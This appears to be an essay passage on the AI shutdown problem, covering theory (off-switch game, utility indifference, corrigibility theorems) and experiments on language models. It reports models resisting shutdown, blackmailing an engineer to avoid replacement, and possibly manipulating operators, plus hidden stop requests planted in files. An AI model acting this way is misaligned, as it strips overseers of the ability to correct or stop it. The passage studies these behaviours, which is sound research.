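Bengio doubted that people would have that time. Mistakes used to be limited and local, he wrote, because the people making them were weak. As agents become more powerful, they can exploit a bad objective more easily and do more damage, which leaves little time or warning to react. Russell argues in the book that switching a machine off, fixing it and trying again worked when machines were stupid and limited in scope. A more capable machine's best plan might include deceiving people into thinking its objective is reasonable.

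LeCun's remedy also depends on the machine accepting updates, but a fixed objective gives the machine an incentive to prevent them, as in the coffee example. If there is a 0.1 chance that the owner will change the robot's task from coffee to tea, the robot gains 0.1 of a coffee on average by preventing the change.

LeCun suggested that if AI systems became able to foil people's attempts to set their objectives, equally powerful systems could set the objectives instead. He compared them to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where one neural network produces outputs such as images and the discriminator judges whether they look real. Bengio, who had worked on these networks, replied that discriminators tend to be biased. If the discriminator stays fixed, the other network ends up producing a single kind of output that the discriminator happens to accept, so a fixed discriminator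 has the same weakness as a fixed objective.

The two sides also disagreed about how much risk is acceptable. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of fixing the problem, while Russell was not, because the remaining risk was existential. LeCun held that existential threats have to be "explicitly designed as such". Russell pointed to climate change, which nobody designed. People created corporations to pursue profit, and he argued that fossil-fuel companies then outwitted the rest of the human race. This is a good counterexample to LeCun's claim, although the companies were made up of people who could understand what they were doing.

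### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell's alternative is to stop giving machines a fixed objective. A machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, and it should start out uncertain what they are and learn about them from human behaviour. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) analyses how this design affects a machine's incentive to avoid shutdown.

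The robot in the game has a plan and three choices. It can carry out the plan without consulting the human. It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. Or it can announce the plan and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's payoff from carrying out the plan is the plan's value to the human, which only she knows. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the plan being worth +1 and 0.4 to it being worth −1.

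- Act at once: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Wait for the human: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

The robot waits, because the human will use the switch only when the plan is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the other choices, and is better whenever the robot is unsure whether the plan is good or bad.

Russell's coffee example represents the human only as a 0.1 chance that the robot will be unable to finish. A press of the switch therefore gives the robot no information about whether its plan is good, and the robot never does better by waiting than by choosing the better of acting immediately and switching itself off. In the off-switch game, a press is evidence that the plan was a mistake. The designers no longer have to list workarounds such as moats, covers and errands, because the robot has no reason to look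 for them. Uncertainty alone would not achieve this, because a robot that cannot learn more about its objective behaves exactly as if the average of the possibilities were its fixed objective.

A robot that is too unsure of itself defers so much that it gets little done. Strengthening its incentive to wait makes it less useful, and this loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from.

### Objections to the off-switch game

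The calculation assumes that the human never makes a mistake. Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.6 − *e*, and the robot waits only if *e* is below 0.4. If the robot is 95% sure that its plan is good, acting at once is worth 0.9 and waiting is worth 0.95 − *e*, so it waits only if *e* is below 0.05. With these payoffs, the robot defers only if it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

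Russell thinks this is right. A self-driving car should not let a naughty two-year-old switch it off in the middle of the freeway. That makes sense for a toddler, but the robot uses its own estimate of human error to decide whom to treat like one. Russell acknowledges in his 2022 essay that this estimate is hard to make. A machine that watched someone lose at chess and assumed the player was perfectly rational might conclude that the player wanted to lose.

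Even a perfectly rational human may lack information that the robot has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), another paper Russell co-wrote, gives the example of an assistant that has code for deleting files. The human knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of an operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. New-system code can crash the old system, while old-system code fails harmlessly on the new one. The pair's expected payoff is 1 if the assistant always asks first, but 1.75 if it runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code. Bypassing the human serves her interests here, but she loses the chance to say no. Giving her more information can make the best assistant defer less.

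A further objection is that the robot's incentive to let people overrule it shrinks as it learns, and disappears once it has learned everything it can from them. Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, call this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), which explains the dispute between MIRI and Russell's centre at Berkeley, describes an imaginary AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is, but this uncertainty doesn't make it reconsider the paperclips.

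Russell argues in *Human Compatible* that a robot that initially gives some probability, however small, to a person's true preferences will become more accurate as it becomes more certain. By the time it stops deferring to her, she will have no reason to switch it off. But if the robot rules out her true preferences from the start, it may become certain of something false. In his example, a robot convinced that a paperclip is worth between 25 and 75 cents to its owner, when the true figure is 12 cents, will settle on 25 cents and stop listening. Russell's solution is for the robot never to rule anything out, including things nobody has thought of, such as the colour of the sky. He wrote that he knew of no working robot that did this.

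This reply answers the critics only if designers can build a learner that correctly infers what people value. Designers no longer have to write down human values, but they must still specify which values are possible and how behaviour reveals them, and a gap there can do the same damage as a gap in an objective. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) shows that a robot is less obedient than it should be if its model omits something people care about, and more obedient if its model has extra, irrelevant features. Designers who are unsure which features to include should therefore include too many rather than too few.

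Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that an ordinary programming error could make a robot ignore a shutdown order. In his game, the robot's reward function has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that the robot doesn't know about. In half of those cases, the robot takes a path worth −50 to the human and ignores her order to shut down. That 5% chance lowers the game's expected value by 2.5, and the best possible outcome is worth only 2, so she loses on average whatever she does. Carey argues that a shutdown button is meant for when all other assurances have failed, so it should depend on one small verified module instead of the robot's whole model of human values.

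Hard-coding the robot to obey the shutdown order solves the problem in his game, and the human's expected value is then 0.9. But if the faulty robot can also take a route on which the button doesn't work, it takes that route, and the human again faces an expected loss.

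## What later theory and experiments show about added safeguards

The penalties in the coffee example leave the robot's 0.1 gain from avoiding shutdown in place but subtract points when the robot acts to obtain it. Designers could instead remove the gain by giving the robot 1 point, the value of the coffee, whenever a person switches it off.

- Leave the switch alone: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.0
- Cover the switch: 1 − 0.01 = 0.99

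The robot leaves the switch alone and has no reason to send anyone on an errand, because every way of avoiding shutdown now has a downside and no benefit. The idea goes back to *Utility indifference* (2010), in which Armstrong imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. An AI with something to lose would try to take control of the detonator or the guard, while one indifferent to being stopped would have no reason to.

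An added objective can therefore remove the incentive to stay on, at least in this calculation. The difficulty is what else the payment does.

### Faults in the payment

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. They looked for an objective that would make an agent shut down when a button was pressed, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. The agent also had to pass this behaviour on to any systems it built. None of the proposals they examined met all their requirements, according to the abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2014).

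One requirement was that the agent should tend to repair its safety measures, but the compensated robot does not. Suppose its switch comes loose, and the battery power needed to fix it would lower the robot's score by 0.01. The robot scores 1.0 if it leaves the switch broken and 0.99 if it repairs it, so it leaves the switch broken. It would also disconnect a working switch if that saved a little power. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) addresses this fault with a safety layer that gives agents an incentive to protect the layer's key parts. The paper's proof covers worlds without hostile forces strong enough to break the layer.

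The reward for shutdown must also be the right size. If covering the switch and pressing it each carry a penalty of 0.01, the robot covers the switch when the reward is below 0.9 and presses it when the reward is above about 1.01. The right size also depends on the robot's chance of making coffee. If the coffee machine jams and that chance falls to half, a reward of 1 makes shutdown the better outcome. If the robot cannot reach the switch, it might then frighten someone into pressing it.

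Soares and colleagues raised this danger of manipulation, but Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, think it is not so serious. They propose building agents whose goal is to be shut down. If such an agent worked out how to escape human control, it would switch itself off instead of doing harm.

In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proves three theorems that show how general the difficulty is. He first proves that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button unpressed will try to prevent the press, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to cause it. The second theorem shows that such preferences are hard to avoid. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and always prefers more facts to fewer when the runs are the same length. If the agent can compare every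 pair of outcomes and its preferences are consistent, it can be neutral between a short run and a long one in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs.

The same thing happens to the robot that is rewarded for being shut down. A reward of 1 makes it indifferent between shutdown and delivering one cup. If it learns that it can deliver two, leaving the switch alone is worth 1.9 and covering it is worth 1.99, so it covers the switch. Armstrong's later version adjusts the reward to keep the agent indifferent. Thornley thinks this shows some promise, but he notes that Soares and colleagues found several ways in which such agents still fail.

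Thornley's third theorem shows that agents that care about the future will sometimes give up part of their goal now to control the shutdown button later, and that more patient agents will give up more. The battery power needed to cover the switch is therefore a weak deterrent to a robot that plans far ahead.

### Does caring about people solve it?

One of Thornley's conditions is that the agent doesn't mind having tampered with the button. LeCun's proposal to hard-wire submission to humans would break this condition by making the agent averse to tampering. Thornley doubts that training could reliably instill this aversion, because "tampering with the button" is a complex concept and engineers cannot yet predict or explain much of what AI systems do. They could not be confident that the aversion was general and strong enough.

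Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, defends something close to the several-objectives answer. He argues that staying on may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole, which might include respect for human preferences. He compares the agent to his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting on a walk but drops it when asked. As in the off-switch game, a request to shut down is also evidence that something is wrong, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will not treat obeying and disobeying as equally good.

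This is a good objection to the claim that almost any agent will resist shutdown. It puts the burden of proof on people who predict catastrophe, who must say which goals a machine will have and how much weight each will carry. An engineer who relies on the machine behaving well must answer the same questions. The dog is reassuring partly because it cannot do much damage.

Thornley's own approach is to train agents that compare only runs of equal length. Such a robot would prefer two cups of coffee to one within the next hour, but have no preference between running for an hour and running for a day. Thorstad describes experiments in which agents trained this way collected coins in small grid worlds and chose at random between short and long games. He objects that the agents keep choosing at random even when the long game offers far more coins, which is a lot to give up for safety.

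### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) comes closer to the machine with priorities that Rossi asked for in 2019. Its agent has five objectives, weighted to put safety first. The weights below are an example.

| Objective | How the agent gains or loses points | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for the human's decision, −1 for acting or shutting down without it | 10 |
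| Switch access | Loses points for changing the chance that the switch works | 7 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything it tells the human is true, −1 otherwise | 6 |
| Caution | Loses up to 1 for closing off other things that could have been achieved | 5 |
| Task | Usefulness of the job, limited here to between −1 and +1 | 1 |

The robot loses 20 points on deference if it acts without the human's decision. It could gain at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 points on truthfulness, caution and the task combined, so it waits. A job worth 1,000 points cannot outweigh the safeguards, because the designers capped the task reward and set the other weights to match.

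Nayebi proves that in a single round a robot following the best policy always waits for the human, leaves the switch as it is, tells the truth and avoids irreversible steps. Within those limits it does the job as well as it can. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, it waits however unreliable the human is, so it would also wait for Russell's naughty two-year-old. The switch objective penalises any change in the chance that the switch works, including an improvement, so it gives the robot no reason to repair a broken switch.

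The paper also proves that no single reward can make an agent corrigible across a certain class of problems. This doesn't rule out adding terms together, because the proof assumes that shutdown earns nothing and that catastrophes earn a positive reward. Nayebi's agent adds its five scores into one total, and its safety comes from what the scores measure and how far apart their weights are.

Nayebi also proves that an obedient robot is not necessarily beneficial. To guarantee that people do not end up worse off, he assumes a human who switches the robot off whenever its plan can be expected to turn out worse than stopping.

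The extension to many rounds covers only robots that give little weight to future rewards, whereas the robots Russell worries about plan far ahead. It requires the caution margin, which can be no larger than the caution weight, to exceed 2*M*γ/(1 − γ). Here γ is the discount factor, the value of a reward one step away relative to an immediate one, and *M* is the sum of the four safety weights plus the largest possible weighted task reward. Since the other three safety weights are larger than the caution weight, *M* is more than four times that weight, and the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. Widening the gaps between the weights doesn't remove this limit, because it also increases *M*.

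Even so, the design is a gain for the several-objectives side. Five objectives are far fewer than a full value specification, and the list can be short because the human holding the switch decides what is good. But somebody still has to measure obedience, truthfulness and impact, and Nayebi acknowledges that the risk of a machine gaming its objective now depends on how good these measurements are. Existing measures work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), and he says agents working for hours will need better ones.

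### Telling language models to allow shutdown

Russell and LeCun also disagreed about how systems would behave in practice, and researchers can now test this on language models. Palisade Research gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time, according to Thorstad. When Palisade told the models in advance to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% when Palisade told it that the instruction to allow shutdown took priority over all others.

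Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports a different result for Grok 4, whose resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter wording. The difference may be because Palisade tried its instructions both in the user's message and in the system prompt, the background text a developer supplies. Palisade thought unclear instructions explained some of the resistance but could not explain all of it.

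In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind tested the unclear-instructions explanation in a similar set-up. They counted Gemini 2.5 Pro as complying only if it immediately took the step that would shut it down. It did so in 7% of 1,000 runs without any instruction about shutdown, and in 84% when they told it to allow shutdown. Compliance rose to 100% when they told it that shutdown came before everything else and that it should keep asking for problems, and stayed there when they added that a newer model would replace it. With the clearer wording, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. All three models complied every time when the shutdown request came after they had finished the maths.

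Gemini's written reasoning suggested that it was trying to finish its task, and often raised the possibility that the shutdown warning was part of a puzzle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the set-up provides little evidence of a drive to survive. This seems right, but it does not count against Russell, because his coffee robot has no survival drive either. A model that resists shutdown only until it has finished its maths behaves much as his example predicts. Instructing the model to put shutdown first also worked, as LeCun and Rossi would have expected.

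Commenters on the study disagreed about how reassuring this was. One thought developers could probably fix each bad behaviour with an explicit instruction, but doubted that an instruction about shutdown would prevent the next bad behaviour. Another replied that much of the alignment problem becomes easier if people can get a model to obey goals and limits stated in plain language.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) supports the first commenter. The researchers asked 23 models whether a company should replace an AI system with a slightly better one, casting each model first as the existing system and then as its replacement. They counted how often a model opposed the change in the first role and backed it in the second, given identical facts. For one version of Qwen3-30B the rate was 76.6%. A general instruction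 to be honest, helpful and harmless made almost no difference, while a specific instruction to accept replacement cut the rate to 32.1%. In a version trained to reason at length, the specific instruction cut the rate from 33.2% to 3.2%. The test measures advice given in a role, so it is less direct evidence about off switches than Palisade's.

### Can the model tell who is asking?

A model might also ignore a shutdown request because the request could be fake. In *ShutdownMod* (2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, gave seven newer models a way to check. The team inserted a stop request into recorded sessions of software work and let the model verify the sender's signature before answering. In 63,000 tests, models failed to comply with 0.8% of requests on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in conversations recorded with real developers.

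The team also ran the two sets of coding tasks without the signature check and hid shutdown requests in files that the models read while working. A model should ignore a hidden request because it does not come from the operator. The table shows the results for the second set, Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Did not comply, check available | Did not comply, no check | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
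| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Much of what looks like resistance is therefore doubt about who is asking, and a stranger can easily stop a model that obeys every request. But doubt does not explain all of the resistance, because 61% of the failures in the developer conversations came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models gave finishing the task first as their reason.

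These rates are low for the best models, but the tests begin only when the request arrives. Biyani and colleagues point out that a model that manipulated its operator into never making the request would score as fully compliant. The coffee robot would also pass if it avoided the request by sending its owner out on an errand.

### Telling models not to harm people

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested the safeguard that LeCun and Zador had in mind, an instruction not to harm people. The researchers placed 16 models in fictional companies, gave them harmless business goals and let them send email, as described in DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment* (2025). In one scenario, summarised in Willison's *Agentic Misalignment*, a model learns that the engineer about to replace it is having an affair. Models often attempted blackmail. Most did so even when they had no explicit goal and the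 planned replacement shared their goals. Anthropic suspected that the causes were a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up.

Explicit safety instructions did not stop the harmful behaviour, according to the forum post *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*. Added safeguards did worse here than in DeepMind's work, perhaps because the scenario gave the models only bad ways to keep their position and pushed them towards using one.

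Newer models do better on the same scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage in a small number of runs. It found mostly refusals, though some answers ran out of space before reaching a decision. Because Anthropic had published the scenarios, the paper calls for harder and less public ones.

### An instruction is not an objective

None of these experiments directly tests a safeguard term. In the coffee example, a penalty of 10 is part of the calculation that selects the robot's action, so the robot cannot ignore it. A term in a training score shapes the model's parameters, even if, as Turner warned, the model does not end up pursuing the score. An instruction in a prompt is text that the finished model reads. It changes neither the score nor the parameters, and its effect depends on how earlier training taught the model to respond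 to such text.

Palisade gave a model two text instructions, to solve maths problems and to allow shutdown, and left it to decide which mattered more. If the model resists shutdown in such a test, that shows it ranked the instructions badly or misunderstood them, not that a large enough penalty would fail. Success is equally limited evidence. Biyani and colleagues note that their tests cover only goals given in the prompt, and that a model with a bad goal acquired in training might resist more. An instruction that reliably makes a model stop working on maths problems could still fail against such a goal.

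### Were the models playing a part?

Some critics think tests like these reveal more about their designers than about the models. In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* examined a story Geoffrey Hinton had told about a chatbot that tried to avoid being replaced. The testers had told it to achieve its goal "at all cost" and that "nothing else matters". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell added that a person sent to fetch coffee doesn't try to gather the world's resources or make sure nobody can interfere.

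The essay is right that a model following such instructions has not shown that it wants to live. But a model told that nothing else matters resembles the coffee robot, with one objective and no safeguards, and it behaved roughly as Russell would predict. Hinton's answer to the magazine was essentially Russell's argument. Mitchell's comparison with people repeats LeCun's point, and it depends on the machine having the other concerns that people have.

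The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo told the magazine that only a system that has to maintain its own body could care about surviving. He may be right, but a robot can block its off switch without caring about anything.

In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, published in March 2026, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that people project their own evolved instincts onto machines. He points out that no chess program resists being unplugged just before checkmate, but a chess program's model of the world contains only the board. Boudry would give AI systems goals that apply only while they are running, and in the full essay at Human Progress he suggests a rule that sets the reward to zero if the machine resists shutdown.

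The rule works well when shutdown is unlikely. With a 0.1 chance of shutdown, covering the switch stops being worthwhile once the robot has about a one in eleven chance of being caught. The rule is weakest when someone is already reaching for the switch. If shutdown is certain, the robot scores zero whether it accepts shutdown or is caught resisting, so any chance of escaping detection makes resistance the better choice. Giving the robot a score below zero for being caught resisting, or a reward for shutting down, would fix this, though designers would still have to define resistance.

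Boudry also dismisses the blackmail test as a staged drama. He argues that the scenario was full of clues pointing towards blackmail, and that the model continued the story as its training data suggested. Role-played blackmail would still harm its victim, and Boudry concedes that even role-play is a good reason not to give today's agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts. Mitchell makes a similar concession.

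ShutdownMod's developer conversations are a better answer to the charge of staging, because they contain ordinary work and no plot. Two other AI models judged whether each transcript came from a test. They gave these conversations an average score of 0.79 after the shutdown exchange, close to the 0.81 they gave records of real use. In these conversations, Qwen failed to comply with 6.1% of requests, Kimi with 1.8% and DeepSeek with 1.7%. The other four models had no recorded failures.
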